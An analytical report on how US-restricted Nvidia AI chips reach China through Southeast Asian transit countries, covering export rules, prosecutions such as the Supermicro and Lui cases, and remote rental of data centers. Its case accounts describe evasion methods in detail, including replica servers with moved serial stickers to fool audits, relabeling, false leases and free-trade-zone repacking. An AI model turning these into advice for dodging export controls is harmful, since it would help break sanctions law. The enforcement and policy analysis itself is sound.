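# Transit countries for restricted AI chips: how the chips pass through them and what US enforcement does to their economies

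## Background: the controls on AI chips and the role of third countries

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US license to ship advanced AI chips to China, and until 2026 officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Chinese companies have still obtained some of these chips through third countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and have used others remotely in data centers there. A country is a conduit country if restricted chips, or access to them, pass through it to a buyer who could not lawfully get them directly, whether or not its government approves.

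The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules on AI chips and decides on license applications. Some of the chip traffic through transit countries breaks these rules, but some of it apparently complied with them for long periods, and much of the dispute since 2023 is about which shipments broke them.

### The chips and the companies that handle them

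An AI chip is a high-performance processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that data centers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, leads the market, and AMD is its main American rival. Two Nvidia models matter most for the trade with China, the H100 of 2022 and the H200 of 2024. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, both contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The H100 has five stacks of fast memory around the die, and the H200 has six stacks of a newer kind, so the H200 is better at running trained models although it calculates no faster. Nvidia has since released much more powerful chips.

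Buyers usually buy AI chips in servers, which typically hold eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, or in whole racks of 72 GPUs that work as one machine. Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry (usually TSMC in Taiwan) manufactures it, and a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds it into a machine. A distributor may then sell that machine to a data center operator, which either uses it or rents it out. The goods can change owner or country at each step, and a company early in the chain may know little about later buyers.

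Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance want these machines for the same reasons American ones do, and Chinese-made chips have not met the demand. The best public measure of that demand comes from a November 19 press release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Sellers had applied to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. The applications may overstate demand, because they are not orders and sellers who expect officials to cut the number have a reason to ask for more. Even after a heavy discount for this, the gap between demand and approved supply is large, and before 2026 the legal supply of top-end chips was close to zero.

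### Total processing performance

The US rules sort chips mainly by performance, whatever the brand. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology checked over 900 products for CSET's *A Growing Yard* against three criteria: total performance, performance density (roughly, performance for the size of the chip), and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Total performance is the one that keeps returning in the law. Its full name is total processing performance (TPP), and the formula is

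TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. It also multiplies by bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles, to put fast, less precise arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale.

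For the H100, the online glossary Computing Power gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Half of that is 494.5 MacTOPS, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The usual figure is 15,832, and the difference comes from rounding in the 989. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the US control thresholds. The TPP figures below come from *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review.

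| Hardware | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 164 |

TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, not its memory, so the H100 and H200 have the same TPP. BIS has since added a separate limit on memory speed to one of its rules.

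### How US law applies outside the United States

US export license requirements can still apply after goods leave the United States. If a Malaysian distributor sells an Nvidia server to a university in Shanghai, the shipment is a re-export (a shipment of goods under US rules from one foreign country to another) and needs a US license, just as a shipment from California would. A transfer between two companies inside one foreign country can also need a license.

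Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if the item, or the essential equipment in the plant that made it, is a direct product of certain US technology or software. In practice, this covers any modern AI chip from TSMC. BIS widened the rule's geographical scope in 2023 and again in 2025, and kept it worldwide in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

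Since late 2023 a seller has needed a license for any buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the goods are going. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up cloud or data servers in other countries and training their AI models there. For most destinations outside the groups of countries that BIS already watched, the requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

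Because the test is based on ownership, a data center company with Malaysian owners and a Malaysian parent passes it even if most of its customers are Chinese. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies from China could rent capacity on chips that they could not buy. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some of these rentals, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

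In 2023 BIS began requiring exporters to print a controlled chip's classification on the commercial invoice, partly because companies abroad had asked for it. Those companies could not always tell that the items they received were controlled.

### Four roles for one country

When a newspaper writes that chips "went to Singapore", Singapore may only be the billing address, where the buyer has an office and the seller sends the invoice. The servers may go straight from a factory in Taiwan to another country. The sales by billing address in a chip company's accounts are therefore a poor guide to where the hardware is.

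A country can also be a port of transit, where goods change ships or planes on the way to their destination. This transshipment is lawful in itself, and US rules treat the journey as an export to the final destination. The country becomes a place of re-export when a local company takes delivery and then ships the goods to a new buyer abroad. If that buyer is in China and nobody has a license, the shipment is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or destination that the license or sales terms do not allow.

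A third country can also host data centers. The chips stay there, and customers elsewhere use their computing power over a network. Lawyers call this remote access, and it does not pass through customs.

One deal can combine several roles in more than one country. Suppose a company in Singapore orders servers, has them delivered to a data center in Malaysia, and rents them to a customer in Hangzhou. The seller's accounts show a sale to Singapore and Malaysian customs record an import, while the user is in China. Adding up national figures would count the same servers twice. Customs inspections can catch a re-export, but they can't catch this kind of rental because the chips stay in the country declared on the paperwork.

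### The controls, from 2022 to 2025

BIS issued the first set of controls on October 7, 2022. They required licenses to send advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to China, and restricted equipment for making such chips. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernization and its high-tech surveillance.

A year later BIS tightened the rules. From November 17, 2023 sellers needed a license for China and for most countries in three US export-control groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (arms embargoes). These countries include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS cited the risk of diversion from them to China. Ordinary buyers in groups D:1 and D:4 could expect approval, while buyers with a Chinese parent could expect refusal. The new license requirement did not cover Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil,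 which were in none of the three groups.

The Biden administration tried to close such gaps in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced chips to any country. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, faced few limits. License applications for China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced refusal. Every other country, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, got a default allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (BIS, 2025) exempted small orders, allowing one buyer to receive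 up to 26.9 million TPP a year, around 1,700 H100s, without a license.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, amid protests from the industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, a process that took eighteen months.

The worldwide license requirement stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, but in the meantime nobody applied it, and buyers relied on an announcement. Sellers followed the older rules, which let a company in Kuala Lumpur, Singapore or Bangkok order Nvidia's best chips in any quantity without a license, as long as the seller did not know of a Chinese parent, a Chinese destination or some other forbidden use.

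Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of the most advanced US chips as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review. Their rankings were far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of that is ordinary data center growth in a region with many users, but these countries were also an obvious place for Chinese demand to go once it could no longer be met directly. In November 2026, BIS added a license requirement for these four countries and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

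### Licensed sales to China

While third countries stayed open, the US tightened and then loosened its controls on direct sales to China. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license even for AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia said officials had told it that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). On December 8, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the far stronger H200, with a 25% fee for the US government. He argued that American chips would cut demand for Chinese ones and so keep US companies ahead, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, asked for details of any licenses.

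Since January 15, 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just under the first limit, and Nvidia's B200 is well over it. The seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the applicant must list any remote users from China and several other countries.

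The committee's disclosure shows that companies then got approval for 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, by the count in Mathur (2026), *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, account for 31% of the total. Counted as H200s, the approved chips total about 13.9 billion TPP, more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malaysia or Thailand by default up to 2027.

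Far fewer chips have arrived than the US approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had reached a buyer by May. In July, it reports, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said that its licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The Commerce Department defended the approvals, saying they followed a published rule with significant security requirements. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the department had done any serious national security review. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales, but it did not name any in its press release.

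The January 2026 policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Re-exports to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. A Chinese company can therefore get a case-by-case review for H200s going to a data center in Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

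## How chips are moved to China through third countries

Smuggling chips to China through a third country is easier than smuggling them directly, because the first leg looks legal. Until November 2026, a shipment of servers to Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok usually needed no US license. The shipment is illegal if the people arranging it know the servers will go on to China, but its paperwork looks the same as a legal shipment's.

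Most of the public detail comes from US prosecutors. They can describe only the schemes that they found, and no court has tested most of their allegations yet. A scheme that moves the chips physically usually has five stages:

1. A company in a country such as Malaysia or Thailand orders servers. The seller can compare the order with what it knows about the company.
2. The buyer gives the seller an end-user statement, a document that names who will use the servers and where. The seller's compliance staff decide whether to believe it.
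3. The servers travel to a hub, often an airport or a rented warehouse. Freight companies and customs officers see the papers, which may be accurate up to this point.
4. Someone repacks the servers or gives them a false description.
5. The servers leave for China, sometimes through Hong Kong. Customs officers at the hub have the last chance to open the boxes.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Supermicro, the Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers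 as if for its own use, then diverted the servers to China without a license.

The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to the buyer. The $2.5 billion covers all of the company's purchases. In their release, prosecutors give a figure for the servers diverted to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there. The dates suggest a rush to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's May 15 deadline, though prosecutors do not mention the rule in the release.

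Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1". Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposed to be building AI infrastructure in Thailand. OBON is not a defendant. US officials argue that its orders should have raised suspicion because that many servers need about 100 megawatts of data center space, which OBON did not have.

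A rough calculation supports the officials' figure. In another of the cases, a server with H100 chips was priced at $282,000. At that price, $2.5 billion buys nearly 9,000 servers. Each draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, so together they would need about 90 megawatts before cooling. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running in total, so a new project of this size would have been national news.

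As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's analysis of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang, a Supermicro manager, allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for the servers.

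The inspections came too late to stop the shipments, because a logistics company had already repacked servers in unmarked boxes for the journey to China. For an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replica servers. Prosecutors say the whole scheme used thousands of these replicas. In December the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are at the location listed in the export documents. Sun and a broker allegedly prepared for this visit by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras filmed them doing it.

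A replica with the right sticker can pass an inspection if inspectors only count machines and read serial numbers. It would fail if they asked someone to switch it on, but prosecutors don't mention such a test in their account of either visit. The federal inspection came more than two years after the scheme began, which was around October 2023 according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

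Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to the three conspiracy counts in the original indictment and to a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. His guilty plea is the first in the case and is strong evidence that someone diverted servers, although it proves nothing about the other two men. His sentencing is expected in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, and Chang was still a fugitive in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial was delayed from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense. The export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling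 and fraud counts carry up to five years each.

Supermicro is not a defendant. The company described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies and an attempt to get around its controls in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun, and Liaw later resigned from the board. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the defendants had deceived the company as well. Its independent directors opened an investigation, and the company has since dismissed several employees.

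The holds and audits are the best evidence for Supermicro's version, since a company set on making the sales would not have delayed them. Shareholders suing the company accuse it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China. One of the men who allegedly got the holds lifted was a founder and director, so his actions are harder to separate from the company's than a junior salesman's would be. Alibaba, which some reports name as the final recipient, denies receiving the servers.

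### The Lui case

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on September 29, 2026, and federal agents arrested him two days later. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he sent export-controlled servers worth more than $300 million to China. The FBI alleges that the buyer was the Chinese government.

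Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026), which reprints most of the release, describes one order from start to finish. In January 2024 Lui emailed an associate that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers with restricted chips. He attached an export compliance form indicating that the company knew of the US limits on reselling them. Later that month he ordered 27 servers from a US manufacturer for about $7,614,000, or $282,000 each. The servers were shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. In March an associate emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China.

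Several parties each had part of this information. The manufacturer dealt with Earthmade, and prosecutors allege that Lui and his associates gave US manufacturers false papers about the users and destinations. Customs officers and the freight company could see a packing list for 27 servers with GPUs, bound for Malaysia. The list appears to have been accurate, and the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) explains that the trip did not require a license. About two months after the order, the Malaysian official had a full account in writing, but prosecutors did not say what the official did with it.

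The clearest warning sign was that the buyer was a transshipment company, which moves goods for other people and has no obvious use for 70 AI servers. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipment companies in Malaysia. Banks that handled these payments could see shipping firms spending as much as a large data center operator, though they may not have known that Earthmade sold computers. The compliance form did not help either. It reminded the buyer of the law, but anyone planning to break the law could easily sign it. If prosecutors are right, the form's main effect was to prove that the people involved knew the rules.

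A background check on Earthmade might also have raised questions. Lui ran a hot pot restaurant until 2021 and founded Earthmade that year, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*. Prosecutors say that within three years the company was handling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. This history was a good reason to ask who the customers were, though it would not have justified a refusal on its own, because new companies do grow fast in this market.

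Lui pleaded not guilty on October 5. The judge released him on bail of about $1.5 million, secured by three properties, and barred him from leaving the country or opening new bank accounts. His lawyer told the court that Lui had known since 2025 about an investigation into a New York associate and had not fled. The lawyer added that the associate, whose case involved $2.5 billion, had also received bail. The Supermicro indictment, which prosecutors filed in New York, involves the same amount, but the announcement of Lui's arrest does not link the cases.

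### The Gigabyte rack

In the Supermicro and Lui cases, prosecutors allege that insiders or resellers lied to a manufacturer. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte describes a sale in which the paperwork was in order but the machine still reached China.

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data center in Shanghai had installed a Gigabyte GB300 NVL72 rack containing 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Three days later, Gigabyte confirmed that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said the rack should not have been in Shanghai and that the company did not know how it got there.

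Gigabyte had run the usual checks. It had obtained the required export permits, and the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. Gigabyte also told its customers they could not rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It called the rack a sample unit and said it had since made a few small deliveries to the same customer. Sales to Malaysia did not yet need a US license, so no US official would have reviewed this one beforehand. Gigabyte did all its checks before delivery and apparently learned where the rack was from a news report about a year later.

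Bloomberg found the rack through its serial numbers in Chinese financial documents; the permits and the contract had not shown where it was. A Shanghai company had pledged the rack as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. The loan was probably secured by other equipment as well, because one rack is worth much less than that. In a sale that the Wall Street Journal traced, 32 racks of the previous model cost around $100 million, or about $3 million each. Lenders want to identify their collateral exactly, so the borrower had to list the serial numbers, which a smuggler would prefer to hide.

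Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier argued that these racks would be hard to smuggle because of their size and weight, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. Size and weight are more of an obstacle to a person with a suitcase than to a freight company. This rack had already made one international trip, to Malaysia, and the same kind of truck and aircraft could take it to Shanghai.

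Gigabyte has not named the customer, and it is unclear who moved the rack or when. The Shanghai data center has links to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to control Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, but Liu said the Malaysian buyer was not among the companies Washington had just blacklisted.

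No one has been publicly charged over the rack. Gigabyte said on November 30 that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. The company has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop deliveries if the customer broke the agreement. It also plans to check more closely where buyers come from and who their shareholders are. Those checks would help detect a Chinese company buying through a local front, but would be less useful against an independent Malaysian company that decides to resell.

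### What Nvidia checks

The final buyer of an Nvidia chip usually buys it from another company. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* quotes a statement in which an Nvidia spokesperson said the company's compliance team evaluates partners before they receive products. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it obeys the export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorized channels. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed, its largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

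Critics say the warning signs were visible without tracking individual servers. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never received a straight answer on how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. Asked about OBON, Nvidia rejected the idea that a buyer without data center space should have alarmed it. It called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia argued that a young company can borrow against its servers, and that the loans help it find data center space.

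Nvidia is right that companies sometimes buy chips before their buildings are ready, and a seller that refused all of them would lose honest customers. But this does not explain $2.5 billion of orders over about two years as easily, because chips lose value as newer models appear, which gives honest buyers a strong reason to switch them on quickly. Anyone can ask where the chips are running, and the question is also relevant to the legal test of what a seller "knows". Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers, though, and officials' complaints about what it should have noticed fall well short of that test.

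Nvidia added that Chinese buyers do not need to smuggle because Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, has made progress. This is hard to reconcile with the applications to ship 3.4 million American AI chips to China, even if sellers padded the numbers.

Government policy also left much of the checking to companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let US officials examine buyers as well as exporters. A former senior Commerce official told the Wall Street Journal that the Trump administration pushed that work onto companies when it decided not to enforce the rule. Governments in transit countries often know even less about the buyers. On November 30, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records so that the authorities could check how the chips were used. With those records, Malaysian officials could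 at least ask each buyer to show them the machines.

### Operation Gatekeeper: smuggling from inside the United States

Operation Gatekeeper, which US officials announced in December 2025, is a useful comparison because the deception took place mostly in the United States. Its central figure, Alan Hao Hsu, and the Texas company he ran, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu's sentencing was due on February 18, 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

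More than $50 million of the money came by wire transfer from China. The Wire China found one such payment in the court papers. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global, apparently a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. To Lenovo, this was an order from a Texas company, and a sale inside the United States needed no export license.

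Prosecutors charged two more men in the same operation. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly obtained chips through straw buyers, who did not name the real customer. Workers at US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly organized people to inspect the goods, agreed to tell them not to mention China, and discussed a cover story to recover chips that federal officers had detained. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, notes that Gong and Yuan each worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, according to the charges. Both men were in custody in December 2025, when the charges were still unproven.

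The Gatekeeper case had nearly every element of the Southeast Asian schemes: a false buyer, money from China, new labels and a false description. Smugglers can do all of this in Texas or New York without a transit country. In some of the orders, third countries may have mattered mainly as destinations named on forms, because the buyers told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Hsu did route some shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

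Shipping through a transit country makes it easier to get chips past US customs. An exporter can accurately declare a server bound from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, as apparently happened with Lui's 27 servers, and lie only about where it goes next. An exporter who ships directly to China or Hong Kong without a license has to disguise the goods themselves, and US customs officers may open the box. Storing and repacking the chips abroad also keeps them out of reach of US search warrants. In the Gatekeeper case, the chips were in US warehouses, where federal agents could seize them, and the government took more than $50 million in chips and cash.

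A buyer in a transit country can also justify a large order more easily. A little-known Texas company would struggle to explain why it needs billions of dollars of servers, whereas a Bangkok company can claim to be building Thailand's AI infrastructure. The amounts in two cases are consistent with this. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China in the Hsu case, Covering Katy reports, while the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved ten times as much in a few weeks. But two cases are too few to settle the matter, and the Supermicro scheme also had a company director on the inside, which may have mattered more than the Bangkok address.

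### Why some ports are attractive

The same few places appear repeatedly in smuggling cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five American prosecutions and lists Southeast Asian transit points, relabeled goods and companies that looked legitimate among the features of the records. Smugglers need a place where goods in transit get light checks and a shipment of expensive electronics doesn't seem unusual.

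Free-trade zones are areas, often inside a port or airport, where traders can store and repack goods without formally importing them or paying import duty. Customs officers generally check goods there less than they check imports. Distributors use the zones legitimately, for example to split up a container from Taiwan and send the parts to several countries, but smugglers can also use them to store servers, change the boxes and send them on. Because the servers never formally enter the country, no local company has to show that it has a use for them. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers, declared as computer parts and awaiting re-export, in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

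Calling the servers computer parts was a sensible choice for a smuggler, because Malaysia has a large chip industry and a growing number of data centers, and computer parts are among the most ordinary goods at the airport. AI servers are also small for their price. The 27 servers in the Lui case cost $7.6 million and would fit in one truck. To find them through random checks, officers would have to open many boxes of real parts and delay honest exporters. In March 2025 Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips because it did not want servers to "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune (2025) reported. Malaysia could monitor the shipments that importers declare as Nvidia servers, but it would miss those that smugglers declare as computer parts unless somebody opened them.

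Layers of resellers make the chips harder to trace. In the Lui case, the servers allegedly went from a US manufacturer to Earthmade, then to a Malaysian company and finally to a buyer in China. Each company needs to know only its own supplier and customer. This protects honest and dishonest sellers alike, because a seller that never meets the final user can say it knew nothing.

Freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies, can serve as one of the layers. In an earlier case against two owners of ALX Solutions, a California company, the Department of Justice counted at least 21 shipments to shipping and forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. When a forwarder is listed as the recipient, an export officer learns where the goods will arrive but not who will use them.

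Singapore offers smugglers credibility. Technology companies normally have regional offices there, so a supplier has little reason to doubt a Singapore firm that claims to be the end user. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports that Singapore prosecutors have brought fraud charges over such claims and that one of the accused, Alan Wei Zhaolun, has pleaded not guilty.

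Thailand appears in another American case besides the Supermicro one. Prosecutors charged three people over an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Smugglers could similarly use any country with good air links and a believable demand for servers, and they can change the destination on an order form much faster than a government can change its customs procedures.

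## How data centers in third countries rent chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can rent servers in a transit country and use them remotely, so no one has to smuggle them into China.

### From the server order to the rental contract

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore orders 125 servers containing 1,000 H100 chips. At the price in the Lui case, they cost about $35 million. The company rents space for them in a data center in Johor or Bangkok, whose owner provides the building, cooling and about 1.25 megawatts of power. The manufacturer delivers the servers there, and the cloud company leases them, perhaps for two or three years, to an AI developer in Hangzhou. The developer's engineers log in remotely and upload their code and data.

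The seller of the servers and the owner of the building both deal with the cloud company, so only the cloud company has to know who the developer is. Even the cloud company may not know what the developer is computing. A company that asked BIS about cloud services in 2008 said that the provider cannot see which program a customer is running.

A developer that rents chips to train a model gets nearly everything it would get from owning them. Training produces a file of model weights, which the developer can copy to China and run on its own chips there. The distance to the data center hardly matters, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another. Renting also spares the developer from paying $35 million upfront.

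A developer that rents chips doesn't control them. If a supplier or a government pressures the cloud company into ending the service, the developer has no machines to keep or resell. It also has to send its data abroad, which Chinese law restricts for some kinds of data, and a military laboratory would have good reason not to trust a foreign cloud company. These drawbacks probably help explain why anyone would smuggle chips when renting them was apparently legal, a question raised by lawyers writing in the National Law Review. Prosecutors allege smuggling worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024 and 2025, while the rental market was open.

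### What the law allowed before November 2026

Renting out chips looked safe because of an advisory opinion that BIS (2009) sent to a company that had asked about cloud services. BIS wrote that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter if a foreign customer took the results home. Americans still needed a license for services that they knew would directly help missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

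Five years later, another company asked BIS whether the opinion also covered software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it (BIS, 2014). BIS reaffirmed its position that year, according to a law firm's article published by Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In its October 2023 rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers, BIS (2023) asked the public what further rules might be needed for cloud customers who develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and how providers could identify those customers. Law firms took this to mean that the rule did not restrict renting. Covington told clients in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) that the rule "does not impose restrictions" on providers of rented computing.

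In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, submitted to BIS, Georgetown's CSET advised against controls on US companies that rent computing to Chinese customers. One reason it gave was that the 2023 rule already covered the most worrying case, the data centers that Chinese cloud companies run outside China.

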